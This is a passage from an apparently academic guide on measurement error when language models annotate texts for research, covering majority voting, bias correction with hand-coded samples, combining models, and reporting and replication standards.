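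More consistent labels were not always more accurate. Wang and Wang compared voted labels with human labels for financial news sentences, again using only those on which the runs disagreed. With voting, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.84, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 0.29 to below 0.23. They suggest that older models may form rigid category boundaries that voting cannot improve. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo was usually wrong about these sentences, so its most common label was usually wrong too. Across a whole collection, both the gain and the loss would be much smaller, because the runs disagreed on only 12% of the news sentences with GPT-4o-mini and 19% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

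### How a vote entrenches a wrong label

If a model labels a yes-or-no text correctly with probability $q$, and $R$ is odd, the majority of $R$ independent runs is correct with probability

$$\sum_{j=(R+1)/2}^{R}\binom{R}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{R-j}$$

A majority vote is more likely to be right than a single run if $q$ is above one half, and less likely if $q$ is below it. A text that the model gets right in 40% of runs comes out right in 32% of five-run votes and 15% of 25-run votes. Voting also makes the problem harder to detect, because two single runs disagree on this text 48% of the time, while two 25-run votes disagree only 26% of the time.

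*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured this effect in yes-or-no judgments of computer code by the open model gpt-oss-120b. On the 20% of judgments that the model usually got wrong, accuracy was 10.5% with one run, 4.4% with a vote among five runs and 0% with a vote among nine. The 0% was guaranteed because the study used the same nine runs to select this group. The other figures illustrate the formula but are not an independent test of it.

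Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised their average accuracy from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, but lowered accuracy on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. The averages rose because the gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses. Annotation is usually easier than answering these questions, so voting should lower accuracy on a smaller share of texts. But if those texts come mostly from one group of companies, voting can increase the bias in a regression while improving overall accuracy.

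How much voting helps also depends on whether the model makes its mistakes on the same items in every run. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, simulated a model that labels 15% of the true "no" items "yes" and 10% of the true "yes" items "no". A vote among ten runs raised accuracy from 86% to nearly 100% when every item had the same risk of a mistake, but voting didn't raise accuracy at all when most mistakes fell on the same items in every run (a correlation of 0.9).

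### Carrying run variation into the standard error

Statisticians use multiple imputation for surveys with missing answers. They fill every gap several times with plausible values, run the analysis on each completed dataset and combine the results. A researcher with $R$ sets of labels can do the same by running the regression once per set. If $b_r$ is the coefficient from run $r$ and $\bar{W}$ is the average of the squared standard errors, the combined estimate is the mean $\bar{b}$, and its variance is

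$$T = \bar{W} + \left(1+\frac{1}{R}\right)B, \qquad B = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(b_r-\bar{b})^2$$

Suppose the label is the outcome, and five runs give estimates of 2.5, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3 and 3.7 percentage points for the difference between large and small companies, each with a standard error of 1. The mean is 3.1 and $B$ is 0.2, so $T = 1 + 1.2 \times 0.2 = 1.24$ and the combined standard error is 1.11.

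That is too large if the noise is independent across texts, because each run's standard error already includes this noise. Regressing the five-run average label on company size gives the same 3.1 points with a standard error of about 0.92. The combined formula is useful mainly for shifts that affect a whole run. If the coefficients vary between runs by clearly more than the $\sqrt{1-\kappa}$ standard errors expected from independent noise, something has shifted entire runs, and the standard error from the averaged labels is too small.

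When the label is a predictor, it matters whether researchers average the labels before the regression or the coefficients after it. Each run's coefficient is attenuated, so their mean is too. In the worked example, the mean of five separate coefficients is still 1.55 points, while a single regression on the averaged labels gives 1.89. Multiple imputation normally avoids this attenuation by using the outcome to fill in the missing predictor. Researchers can hardly do the same with text labels, because showing the model a company's later earnings while it labels the tone of the filing could create the relationship the study is meant to test.

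The method also assumes that the runs are draws from the right distribution for the correct label. If a model wrongly labels the sentence about sufficient cash "positive" in every run, that sentence adds nothing to $B$, and the formula treats the label as certain.

No published study appears to have tested whether this procedure gives accurate intervals for text labels. The closest test uses missing survey answers. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, deleted half of the answers to 140 opinion questions, had language models fill each gap five times, and combined the regressions with the formula above. The 95% intervals should have contained the correct coefficient about 95% of the time. They did so 60% to 78% of the time when the prompts included no examples from other respondents, and at best 91% of the time with examples.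 An established statistical method achieved 88% to 96%. Holtdirk and colleagues note that repeated answers from a language model leave out the uncertainty about the model itself, which proper multiple imputation includes. The intervals may be more accurate for text labels, because labeling a text the model can read is easier than guessing a missing answer, but these results are a reason to treat them with caution.

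### Repeated runs are not extra observations

A more serious mistake is to put every run into the regression as a separate row. Five runs of 1,000 filings then count as 5,000 separate filings. With the label as the outcome and a kappa of 0.775, the ordinary standard error is half as large as it should be. If the label is a predictor, the extra rows don't reduce the attenuation, because each row still contains the noise of a single run.

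Other researchers corrected this mistake in a published study, and its finding disappeared. In that study, published in *JAMA*, von Wedel and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 favors famous universities when it reviews medical abstracts. They paired each of 30 abstracts with each of 30 university names and requested 250 decisions for each of the 900 combinations, or 225,000 in total. The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts with a top-tier university and 37.5% with a mid-tier one. Treating all the decisions as independent gave a highly significant odds ratio of 1.04, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.06.

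*Establishing best practices in large language model research* (Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the data with a statistical model that accounts for similarity among decisions about the same abstract or university. The odds ratio became 1.07 (interval 0.95 to 1.22, p = 0.27). The interval still includes a moderate preference for top universities, so this doesn't prove that the language model was unbiased. The study had only ten universities per tier, and no number of repeated requests could make up for that.

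Gallo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between repeated decisions. With correlation $\rho$, $R$ repeated labels carry as much information as

$$\frac{R}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so their 250 decisions per combination were worth 1.45. The number can never exceed $1/\rho$. Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 yes-or-no judgments from seven open-weight models, ten per item. On the main part of their data, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across all their tests, a standard error that counted the judgments as independent was typically 2.7 times too small.

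Because of this limit, if there are unlabeled texts left, it is usually better to spend money on labeling them than on repeating runs. In the worked example, labeling every text five times improves the power of a test as much as labeling 22% more texts once, and even unlimited runs improve it no more than labeling 29% more texts would. The exception is when the label is a predictor and the size of its coefficient matters, because more texts don't reduce attenuation.

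### Combining several models

Combining labels from different models can correct mistakes only if the models make different ones. On the tweets about incivility, pairs of language models shared about half of their mistakes (0.52). On the articles about political threats, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found an overlap of 0.63, whereas unrelated mistakes would have overlapped by about 0.12. RoBERTa, the classifier trained on human labels, shared fewer mistakes with the language models (0.24 for the tweets and 0.27 for the articles).

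Even adding a model that makes different mistakes doesn't help much if the others outvote it. All five language models missed the same 40% of the articles that coders had marked as a clear threat. RoBERTa labeled more than half of those correctly, but in a vote the other five would have outvoted it every time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the majority vote of nine models was right 72% of the time, while each model alone was right about 68% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of this shortfall. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

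Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore advise against combining models automatically. If the models make errors on the same texts, the researchers recommend using the best model. If the errors fall on different texts, they recommend testing on a hand-coded sample whether a combination does better. They used hand-coded texts to estimate how much weight to give the labels from each of three open-weight models, rather than counting votes equally. After bias correction with 10% of the tweets hand-coded, the weighted labels gave a confidence interval 23% narrower than the best single model did, but no narrower than the interval from the hand-coded tweets alone.

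### A pilot to decide where the calls go

Camuffo and colleagues recommend separate budgets for prompts, models and repeated runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, offers a way to set them. The researcher first runs a small pilot in which every model labels the same texts with every prompt, several times each. With 50 sentences, three prompts, three models and three runs, that takes 1,350 labels. A statistical model then splits the variation into parts that come from the texts, the prompts, the models, their combinations and the repeated runs. Leaving out some of the combinations, the variance of an average label over $N$ texts, $V$ prompts, $M$ models and $R$ runs is

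$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}\times\text{model}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}\times\text{model}}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVMR}$$

More runs reduce only the last term, which is usually tiny already because it is also divided by the number of texts. To shrink the term for models, the researcher has to add models.

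Messing applied the method to 141 chatbot responses that three models rated as safe or unsafe. The choice of rating model accounted for 44% of the variance of the average rating, while repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three models instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three models and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

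These percentages apply to an average, such as the share of unsafe responses. They can be quite different for a regression slope, which doesn't change if one model's ratings are all higher than another's by the same amount. A researcher interested in a slope should also run the regression separately on the pilot labels from each model, prompt and run, and compare the coefficients. With only 50 texts the coefficients will be imprecise, but they all come from the same texts, so most of the sampling error cancels out of the comparison.

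## Correcting estimates with a hand-coded sample

Suppose a model labels 34% of 10,000 texts "yes". To check that share, a researcher draws 500 of the texts at random and has trained people code them without seeing the model's labels. The coders label 30% of the sample "yes", while the model labels 36% of the same 500 texts "yes". The model's share is 6 percentage points too high in the sample, so it is probably too high by about as much in the whole collection. Subtracting the gap gives a corrected share:

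$$0.34 - (0.36 - 0.30) = 0.28$$

Several methods build on this subtraction. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) present design-based supervised learning (DSL) in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. Angelopoulos and colleagues published prediction-powered inference in the same year. Ludwig and colleagues present a version for linear regression and trace the idea to econometric work of the early 1990s.

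The corrected share is 28%, lower than the coders' 30%, because the model labels 36% of the sample "yes" but only 34% of the whole collection. By chance, the sample contains slightly too many texts of the kind the model labels "yes", which could not have been detected from the hand coding alone.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the gap. The coders and the model disagree on 12% of the 500 texts: the model has a wrong "yes" on 9% and a wrong "no" on 3%. The difference between the two labels has a variance of $0.12 - 0.06^2 = 0.116$, and the model's own labels have a variance of $0.34 \times 0.66 = 0.224$. The standard error is therefore about

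$$\sqrt{\frac{0.116}{500} + \frac{0.224}{10{,}000}} = 0.016$$

With hand coding alone, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.21/500}$, or 0.020, and the researcher would need to code about 820 texts to reduce it to 0.016. The uncorrected share has a standard error of only 0.005, but its confidence interval is centered on the wrong value.

### Why the model's errors do not matter

DSL applies the correction to each text separately. Let $c_i$ be the correct label of text $i$, $g_i$ a prediction of that label based on the model's output, and $\pi_i$ the probability that the researcher selects the text for hand coding. Set $h_i$ to 1 if people coded the text and to 0 otherwise. The corrected outcome is

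$$\tilde{c}_i = g_i + \frac{h_i}{\pi_i}(c_i - g_i)$$

In the example, $\pi_i$ is 500/10,000, or 0.05. If $g_i$ is the model's label, the 9,500 texts that nobody hand-coded keep that label. A hand-coded text that the model wrongly labeled "yes" gets $1 + 20 \times (0 - 1) = -19$. This value is far outside the 0 to 1 range of the labels because the text also represents 19 others that nobody checked. The average of all 10,000 values is 0.28.

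The formula works because $h_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$, so $h_i/\pi_i$ is 1 on average over all the samples the researcher might have drawn:

$$E[\tilde{c}_i] = g_i + \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i}(c_i - g_i) = c_i$$

The corrected outcome is right on average even if the prediction is biased, related to a company's earnings or wrong for every text, because the prediction cancels out. Better predictions only make the corrected outcome less variable.

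DSL trains $g_i$ on the hand-coded texts instead of using the model's label directly. In the example, the coders confirm 75% of the model's "yes" labels and overturn about 5% of its "no" labels, so the predictions become 0.75 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. The corrected share is 0.286 with a standard error of about 0.014, as precise as hand-coding roughly 1,000 texts. The prediction for a text must not use that text's hand-coded label, so Egami and colleagues divide the collection into parts and train the predictions for each part on the others.

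The researcher must know each text's selection probability, and none can be zero. The probabilities can differ, so the researcher can sample texts from a rare group more often if the formula uses the right $\pi_i$ for each text. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that coding the most recent, most ambiguous or easiest texts for convenience invalidates the correction. If the researcher in the example had picked 500 easy texts on which the coders and the model always agree, the gap would have been zero and the estimate would have stayed at 0.34. For the same reason, a sample of filings from 2018 to 2020 cannot correct labels for filings from 2024.

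### From a share to a regression

When the label is the outcome, Ludwig and colleagues run two regressions. The first regresses the model's labels on the covariates, which gives $\hat{\beta}$. The second uses the hand-coded texts to regress the model's errors (its label minus the correct one) on the same covariates, which gives $\hat{\lambda}$. The corrected coefficient is

$$\hat{\beta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\beta} - \hat{\lambda}$$

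Their paper prints a plus sign in this equation, but its text tells researchers to subtract, and only subtraction removes the bias.

In the earlier example, a model wrongly flagged 5% of Democrats' civil tweets and 15% of Republicans' as uncivil. Republicans' tweets therefore seemed to be uncivil 3.6 percentage points more often than Democrats', when they were actually uncivil 4 points less often. The errors raised the share of tweets labeled uncivil by 3.5 points for Democrats and 11.1 for Republicans, so $\lambda = 11.1 - 3.5 = 7.6$ and the corrected difference is $3.6 - 7.6 = -4.0$.

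With 10,000 tweets, 500 of them hand-coded and half from each party, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points. It would be 4.0 points using the 500 hand-coded tweets alone, and 0.9 if all 10,000 were hand-coded. The correction gets the sign right on average, but with 500 hand-coded tweets a difference of 4 points will usually be statistically insignificant.

A label used as a predictor needs a different correction, because the regression also squares it, and the square of −19 is 361. The solution is to correct each text's contribution to the equation that the regression solves. If $m_i(x)$ is that contribution when the text has label $x$, the corrected version is

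$$\tilde{m}_i = m_i(g_i) + \frac{h_i}{\pi_i}\left[m_i(c_i) - m_i(g_i)\right]$$

The original DSL paper covers only outcomes. According to Fang and colleagues, the R packages dsl and pspa now correct both outcomes and predictors, while the Python package ppi_py corrects only outcomes.

Researchers who study company filings need to be especially careful, because their predictor is an average of many labels. Suppose a researcher hand-codes 5% of all sentences, calculates corrected values using the model's labels as predictions, and averages them for each company. If the model's labels differ from the hand-coded ones for 12% of sentences and each company has 57 sentences, the correction adds noise with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points to each company's average. If the companies' true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points, this noise shrinks the coefficient to about a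 fifth of its true value.

The researcher should instead select whole companies at random, hand-code all of their sentences, and treat the company as the unit in the formula. This takes a lot of work, since 100 companies with 57 sentences each require 5,700 hand-coded labels.

### What run-level noise does to the correction

The correction doesn't require the model to return the same label on every run. Ludwig and colleagues write their framework for a model with fixed output but note that the results extend to models with random output. Noise between runs makes the gap between the model's label and the hand-coded label vary more, which widens the confidence interval but leaves the estimate valid.

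Averaging several runs helps more when the labels are noisier. If kappa between runs is about 0.775, noise accounts for 0.051 of the 0.116 variance in the gap. Averaging five runs for every text then lowers the standard error from 0.016 to 0.013, as much as hand-coding about 290 more texts would. At a kappa of 0.97, averaging five runs helps only as much as hand-coding about 25 more texts.

The correction also removes shifts that affect a whole run. If a server problem makes the model label more texts "yes" for a day, the share of "yes" labels also rises among the hand-coded texts, and the gap between the model's labels and the hand-coded ones grows by about the same amount.

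This protection works only if the same model version labels the hand-coded texts and the rest, using the same procedure. Suppose the 36% for the sample comes from a pilot in the spring, and the provider updates the model before the researcher labels the full collection. The new version labels 31% of all texts "yes" and would label 33% of the sample "yes". The corrected estimate should be $0.31 - (0.33 - 0.30) = 0.28$. With the gap from the pilot, the researcher instead gets $0.31 - 0.06 = 0.25$, which is almost two standard errors too low. Hand-coding more texts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. An easy fix is to have the new version relabel the hand-coded texts, mixed in at random with all the others.

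Less obvious differences cause the same problem:

- The researcher takes a majority vote of five runs for the hand-coded texts but labels the others only once.
- The prompt contains some of the hand-coded texts as examples, so the model has seen the answers for those texts but not for the rest.
- The researcher rewrites the prompt until it works well on the hand-coded texts, which makes the errors in the sample smaller than those elsewhere.

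Fang and colleagues recommend measuring a prompt's final performance on labels that were not used to develop or choose it. The same rule is sensible for the correction, though it leaves fewer hand-coded texts to correct with. Ludwig and colleagues are less strict and suggest using the validation sample both to find the model and prompt with the smallest bias and to correct the remaining bias. This should do little harm with a few candidates and several hundred texts, but the risk grows as the researcher tries more prompts.

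Once the researcher corrects the labels, every model and prompt estimates the same quantity. Ludwig and colleagues say this protects against searching for a favorable specification. The protection is only partial, because a researcher could still compute many corrected estimates and report the most favorable one.

### How much precision the model's labels add

In tests, the corrections reliably removed bias, but the estimates were not always more precise than those from hand coding alone. Egami and colleagues used 10,000 bills from the US Congress to estimate how a bill's topic relates to its sponsor's chamber, party and ideology. Only DSL and hand coding alone produced confidence intervals that contained the correct coefficient about as often as they should. When half the bills belonged to the category, the typical error with DSL was 14% smaller than with hand coding alone, and 31% smaller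 if the prompt included five examples.

They also estimated how common categories are in 17 other datasets, using 100 hand-coded texts from each. In the misinformation dataset, the model labeled 78% of texts correctly, but the share estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval contained the correct value in fewer than 1% of simulations. With DSL, the interval contained it in 96% of simulations, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand coding alone. In the toxicity dataset, where the model labeled only 57% of texts correctly, DSL still removed the bias but was barely more precise than hand coding alone, with a typical error of 4.9 points compared with 5.0.

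Very small hand-coded samples are less reliable. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), which assembled those 17 tasks, reports that Egami and colleagues tested DSL with only 25 hand-coded texts. Its intervals contained the correct value more than 86% of the time on every task, which can fall well short of the intended 95%. Ludwig and colleagues had better results with larger samples, drawing 5,000 bills at a time and using human labels for 250 of them. For every combination of topic, covariate, model and prompt, the corrected coefficient was more accurate on average than the one from hand coding alone. Results were similar with 125 hand-coded bills.

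Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found no such gain on the tweets about incivility. DSL moved every model's coefficient to within about 2 percentage points of the human benchmark, even for a model that mislabeled 48% of the tweets. But with 10% of the tweets hand-coded, the intervals were wider than those from hand coding alone:

| Labels used | Width of the 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
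| All tweets hand-coded | 8 |
| 10% hand-coded, no model | 25 |
| 10% hand-coded, DSL with the best model | 30 |
| 10% hand-coded, DSL with the worst model | 46 |

Even with 20% of the texts hand-coded, the worst model's interval was 88% wider than the one from hand coding alone. When an interval is 30 points wide, an estimated difference between the parties of less than about 15 points is indistinguishable from zero.

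Their weighted combination of three open-weight models only matched hand coding alone. Its 23% advantage over the best single model stayed about the same with 20% of the tweets hand-coded and fell to 15% with 50%. The gains were smaller on the other two datasets. They fitted the weights using human labels for a separate half of the data, so a researcher with only the 10% sample would estimate the weights less precisely.

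A correction that uses the labels directly helps only if the model's errors vary less than the correct labels do. In the worked example, the errors have a variance of 0.116 and the correct labels have a variance of 0.21, so the model helps. If only 5% of texts belong to the category, the correct labels have a variance of 0.0475, and a model that mislabels more than about 5% of texts will usually make the interval wider.

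Training the prediction on the hand-coded texts should largely prevent this, because a poor model then gets little weight. The very wide intervals suggest that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used single models' labels without this training step. Their method for combining models includes the step, so part of the gain may come from the training rather than from using several models.

Precision depends mainly on the number of hand-coded texts, not on their share of the collection. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that experts code 5–10% of the texts. For a collection of 1,000 texts, 5% is only 50, which would give a standard error of about 0.05 in the worked example. For the 23 million sentences in Yuan's filings, 5% is more than a million, far more than most studies need.

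Researchers should also decide in advance how many texts to hand-code. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals generally lose their coverage guarantee if people watch the results and stop coding once the estimate looks precise enough. It offers intervals for averages that remain valid when coding stops this way.

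### Twenty-one techniques compared

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a hand-coded sample of 25 to 1,000 texts. The least effective way to prevent false positives was to replace the model's labels with human ones where available and keep the rest. This gave a significant result for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses that were not significant with the full set of human labels. Using 100 hand-coded texts and no model labels reduced the rate to about 10%.

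DSL also reduced false positives considerably. Confidence-driven inference, a related method by Gligoric and colleagues, brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 hand-coded texts. It selects texts for hand coding more often when the model is likely to be wrong, corrects for this uneven selection, and adjusts the weight given to the model's labels. But both methods missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

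That comparison makes the corrections look worse than they are, because the uncorrected mixture detects more differences partly by producing significant results whether or not a difference exists. Hand coding alone is a fairer benchmark. With 1,000 hand-coded texts, it gave the best trade-off between false positives and missed or reversed effects at every significance threshold. Its overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, compared with 31% for the best model's uncorrected labels. With only a few hand-coded texts, adding labels from a strong model could lower that rate.

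This result is less favorable to the corrections than those of Egami and colleagues and Ludwig and colleagues. The type of task may explain part of the difference. Several of Baumann and colleagues' tasks have 26 to 48 categories, and each category was tested separately. A category that makes up 2% of the texts appears about twice in a hand-coded sample of 100, which is too few to learn how the model labels it. Some of the 21 techniques also used DSL with a hand-coded sample of the texts with the lowest model confidence, which gives all other texts a selection probability of zero. But the sampling method made little difference to the results, so this cannot explain the main finding.

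Timoneda and Vallejo Vera question the relevance of language models if they always need a human-coded sample. For large projects, they prefer to train RoBERTa on a larger hand-coded set and correct its labels with the same set. They estimate that the average language model needs 18.8% of the texts hand-coded to match the interval that RoBERTa gives with 10%. But they trained RoBERTa on human labels for about 90% of the data, which a researcher who can code only 10% would not have.

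### When the coders are wrong

A correction moves the estimate towards the coders' labels, whether or not those labels are right. If the coders in the worked example label 30% of texts "yes" and careful experts would label 33% "yes", the corrected share is 3 percentage points too low, no matter how many texts the coders label.

In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated regressions with 50,000 texts and two imperfect coders who labeled a random 10%. The true coefficient was 1. Estimates that relied on the coders' labels, including DSL with their majority vote, were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value. The vote did not help because both coders tended to misread the same difficult texts.

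The proposed solution is to apply the correction twice. An expert reviews a random part of the hand-coded texts. The first correction uses the differences between the expert's labels and the coders' labels to adjust the coders' labels, and the second uses those adjusted labels to correct the model's. In the simulations, 94% to 96% of the intervals contained the true value. When the coders' labels were informative, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than when using only the expert's labels. The error was almost no smaller when the coders were poor and the expert reviewed few texts.

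The expert can focus on texts where the coders disagree but must also review some where they agree, because coders can make the same mistake. Chew and Williams suggest hand-coding 10% to 20% of the collection and having the expert review 10% to 25% of those texts. Any bias in the expert's judgments remains in the estimate.

Some texts have no single correct reading, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* criticizes most correction methods for assuming that every text has one correct label. When people disagree about the labels, the corrected estimate reflects how the coders who labeled the sample read the texts, and a different team could get a different value.

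## What to report and archive

In a study that uses language-model labels, a model first turns texts into labels, and a statistics program then turns the labels into estimates. Anyone with the label file, the code and the right software versions can repeat the second step and get the same estimates. The first step is harder to repeat with a commercial model, and impossible once the provider retires it. A replication package therefore needs to include the labels, and preferably the raw responses they came from.

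Vilhuber (2024), in *Reproducibility in an AI World*, describes trying to rerun a small package from 2023, in which a GPT-4 model had listed ways that AI might increase inequality. The script first stopped because it required someone to type in a password. It then failed because OpenAI had removed a command from its software library. After Vilhuber installed the older library, OpenAI's server rejected the request because the account had no credit. When the script finally ran, it produced a different list, though with many of the same themes. Vilhuber, who checks replication packages for several economics journals, points out that most of these are ordinary software problems. But fixing them did not reproduce the original text, which was still available only because someone had saved it.

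A raw response is everything the server sends back, including the model's full answer and the name of the model that produced it. Suppose a request contains ten sentences and the model returns only nine labels because it skipped the fourth sentence. A script that doesn't check the number of labels may then assign the fifth sentence's label to the fourth, the sixth's to the fifth, and so on. The finished label file looks normal, so the mistake can be found only in the raw response.

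### Comparing the proposals

Coqueret, Vilhuber and colleagues propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages, with guidance for authors and data editors. They view labels as random draws, which implies that an article should also report how much the labels vary.

Behavioral scientists have a reporting checklist called GUIDE-LLM, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). According to MCML (2026), a German machine-learning research center, a panel of 80 experts helped create its 14 core items. These include which version of a model the researchers used, and why and how they used it.

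Other proposals are more specific about annotation or archiving. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera provide a disclosure list for political science, and Camuffo and colleagues a checklist for business strategy research. Vilhuber's *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* gives advice on what to archive.

| What to record | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | Camuffo and colleagues | Vilhuber |
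|---|---|---|---|
| Model | exact version and any modifications | provider, version and number format | exact version, never "latest" |
| Prompts | final prompt in full, summary of variants | every variant, with the order of answer options | all prompts |
| Settings | temperature, seed, length limit | temperature, length limit | temperature, seed |
| Machine | hardware and outside services | device and batch size | hardware and software versions |
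| Responses | whether outputs are available | labels and their probabilities | intermediate responses and logs |
| Variation | number of runs and spread of results | agreement between runs, prompts and models | – |
| Human labels | hand-coded texts and coders' instructions | size and selection of the sample | – |
| Estimates | coefficients from several models | coefficients with and without correction | – |

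The lists all include the model, the prompt and the settings, but they differ on how to handle the model's responses. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to release the final analysis data and to state whether the model's outputs are available. Vilhuber recommends keeping intermediate responses, and Higton and colleagues recommend reporting the raw ones. Keeping the responses is the better rule, because a script can save each one as it arrives and nobody can recover an unsaved response later.

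Researchers should record the host and the time with every label, not just once in the article, so that others can check whether the labels shifted when the host changed or at some point during the run.

All three lists include temperature, which many current models no longer accept. For those models, the amount of reasoning is often the more important setting. Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the same two business plans 120 times with little reasoning and 120 times with a lot. The average score rose from 54.6 to 65.0 with more reasoning.

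Researchers should also record what else was in the request. In another test, the same team had models rate a venture on ten criteria, either in one request or in ten separate ones. GPT-4o's scores for one criterion, the structure of the summary, differed by about 15 points out of 100 between the two formats. A study that sends ten sentences per request should record which sentences went together and in what order.

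### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, propose a standard way to report how much labels change. Their Prompt Stability Score has two versions. The intra-prompt score measures agreement between runs of the same prompt. The inter-prompt score measures agreement between the labels the model gives under several software-generated rewordings of the prompt, which are meant to leave the task unchanged. Both scores are Krippendorff's alpha, with runs or prompts in place of human coders.

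Suppose a model labels 100 sentences "yes" or "no" with ten versions of a prompt. It gives 80 sentences the same label every time, half of them "yes", and splits five to five on the other 20. For a split sentence, 25 of the 45 possible pairs of prompts disagree, so the observed disagreement is $0.20 \times 25/45 = 0.111$. Half of all labels are "yes", so the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.5, and the inter-prompt score is

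$$1 - \frac{0.111}{0.5} = 0.78$$

If ten runs of the original prompt split evenly on only five sentences, the intra-prompt score is 0.94. In that case, most of the instability comes from the prompt's wording, as it did in Reiss's early tests of ChatGPT.

A low score indicates inaccurate labels, even before anyone has hand-coded a text. On each of the 20 split sentences, five of the ten prompts must be wrong, whichever label is correct, so the average prompt mislabels at least 10 of the 100 sentences. A high score doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because the prompts could all be wrong on the 80 sentences where they agree.

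In the comparisons described earlier, Llama models often disagreed with other models, even when their own labels were almost identical across reruns. Barrie and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that high stability indicates that a measure is valid and that other models can reproduce the labels. They do acknowledge that a stable model may be consistently wrong, and they expect researchers to test accuracy separately.

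The score is most useful before hand-coding begins, when a researcher can still rewrite an unclear definition. Barrie and colleagues' Python package, promptstability, calculates it. They tried it on six datasets with two versions of the task for each, such as classifying party manifestos as left or right and then placing them on a ten-point scale. Comparing the two versions shows whether the simpler task gives more stable labels.

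### When a replication succeeds

If the labels need not match exactly, researchers have to decide how much difference to accept. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest a margin of two standard deviations for the model's average performance, and they want comparable margins for the spread of its performance, the share of labels that change and the downstream coefficients.

That margin is too narrow when the original study has only a few runs, because it ignores the uncertainty in the mean and the standard deviation. If results vary normally between runs, even a perfectly faithful rerun will often fall outside it:

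| Runs in the original study | Faithful reruns outside two standard deviations | Standard deviations needed to fail only 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 2.4 |
| 50 | 5% | 2.0 |

The last column comes from the usual prediction interval for one new observation. For a coefficient with mean $\bar{b}$ and standard deviation $s$ over $R$ runs, the interval is

$$\bar{b} \pm t_{R-1}\, s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{R}}$$

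where $t_{R-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom.

Any margin based on the spread between runs also makes noisy studies easier to replicate. The F1 scores from Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's three runs of Gemma 4 were so similar that a replication could fail their test by scoring 0.003 higher, a difference that would hardly matter. If a study's coefficient varied between 1 and 5 across runs, almost any replication would pass. Researchers should therefore also state the largest change in the coefficient that would leave their conclusion intact, for example half a standard error.

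If a machine repeats every label exactly, the spread is zero and the rule would allow no change. That is reasonable for a rerun on the same machine, but not on a different type of GPU, which can change some labels. If the original model is no longer available, a rerun with its successor tests only robustness, so a different result doesn't show that the original researchers made a mistake.

### Deciding before seeing the coefficient

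Reporting the number of runs does little good if the researcher chose that number after looking at the results. To prevent this, a plan should set the model version, the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for combining labels before the first regression. It should also say how to handle ties and unusable answers. If a model refuses to label 2% of the sentences and most of those describe lawsuits, dropping them changes the average tone measured for companies in legal trouble.

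Camuffo and colleagues recommend preregistering the combining rule, which means publishing it with a date before the analysis. They also recommend that if kappa between prompts or models falls below 0.4, people review the labels or the researcher redesign the task. That threshold is low, because at a kappa of 0.4 a predictor's coefficient shrinks by 60% if the disagreement is independent noise.

It is harder to check which prompts a researcher tried and rejected. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider it unrealistic to report all of them, and want a summary of what changed and how it affected the output. They concede that this doesn't prevent prompt-hacking. If a script sends every request, it can also save each prompt automatically, so a complete record is less of a burden than they suggest. Vilhuber recommends such logs and suggests adding a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if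 anyone edits the file. The hash can show that nobody altered the log, but it can't show that the log is complete, because a researcher could still run fifty analyses and archive only five.

Under a stricter protocol, the researcher develops the procedure on current models, preregisters the analysis with a list of eligible future models, and runs it on the first of them to be released. Nobody can tune a prompt to a model before its release, so the protocol works even if the researcher tried hundreds of prompts beforehand.

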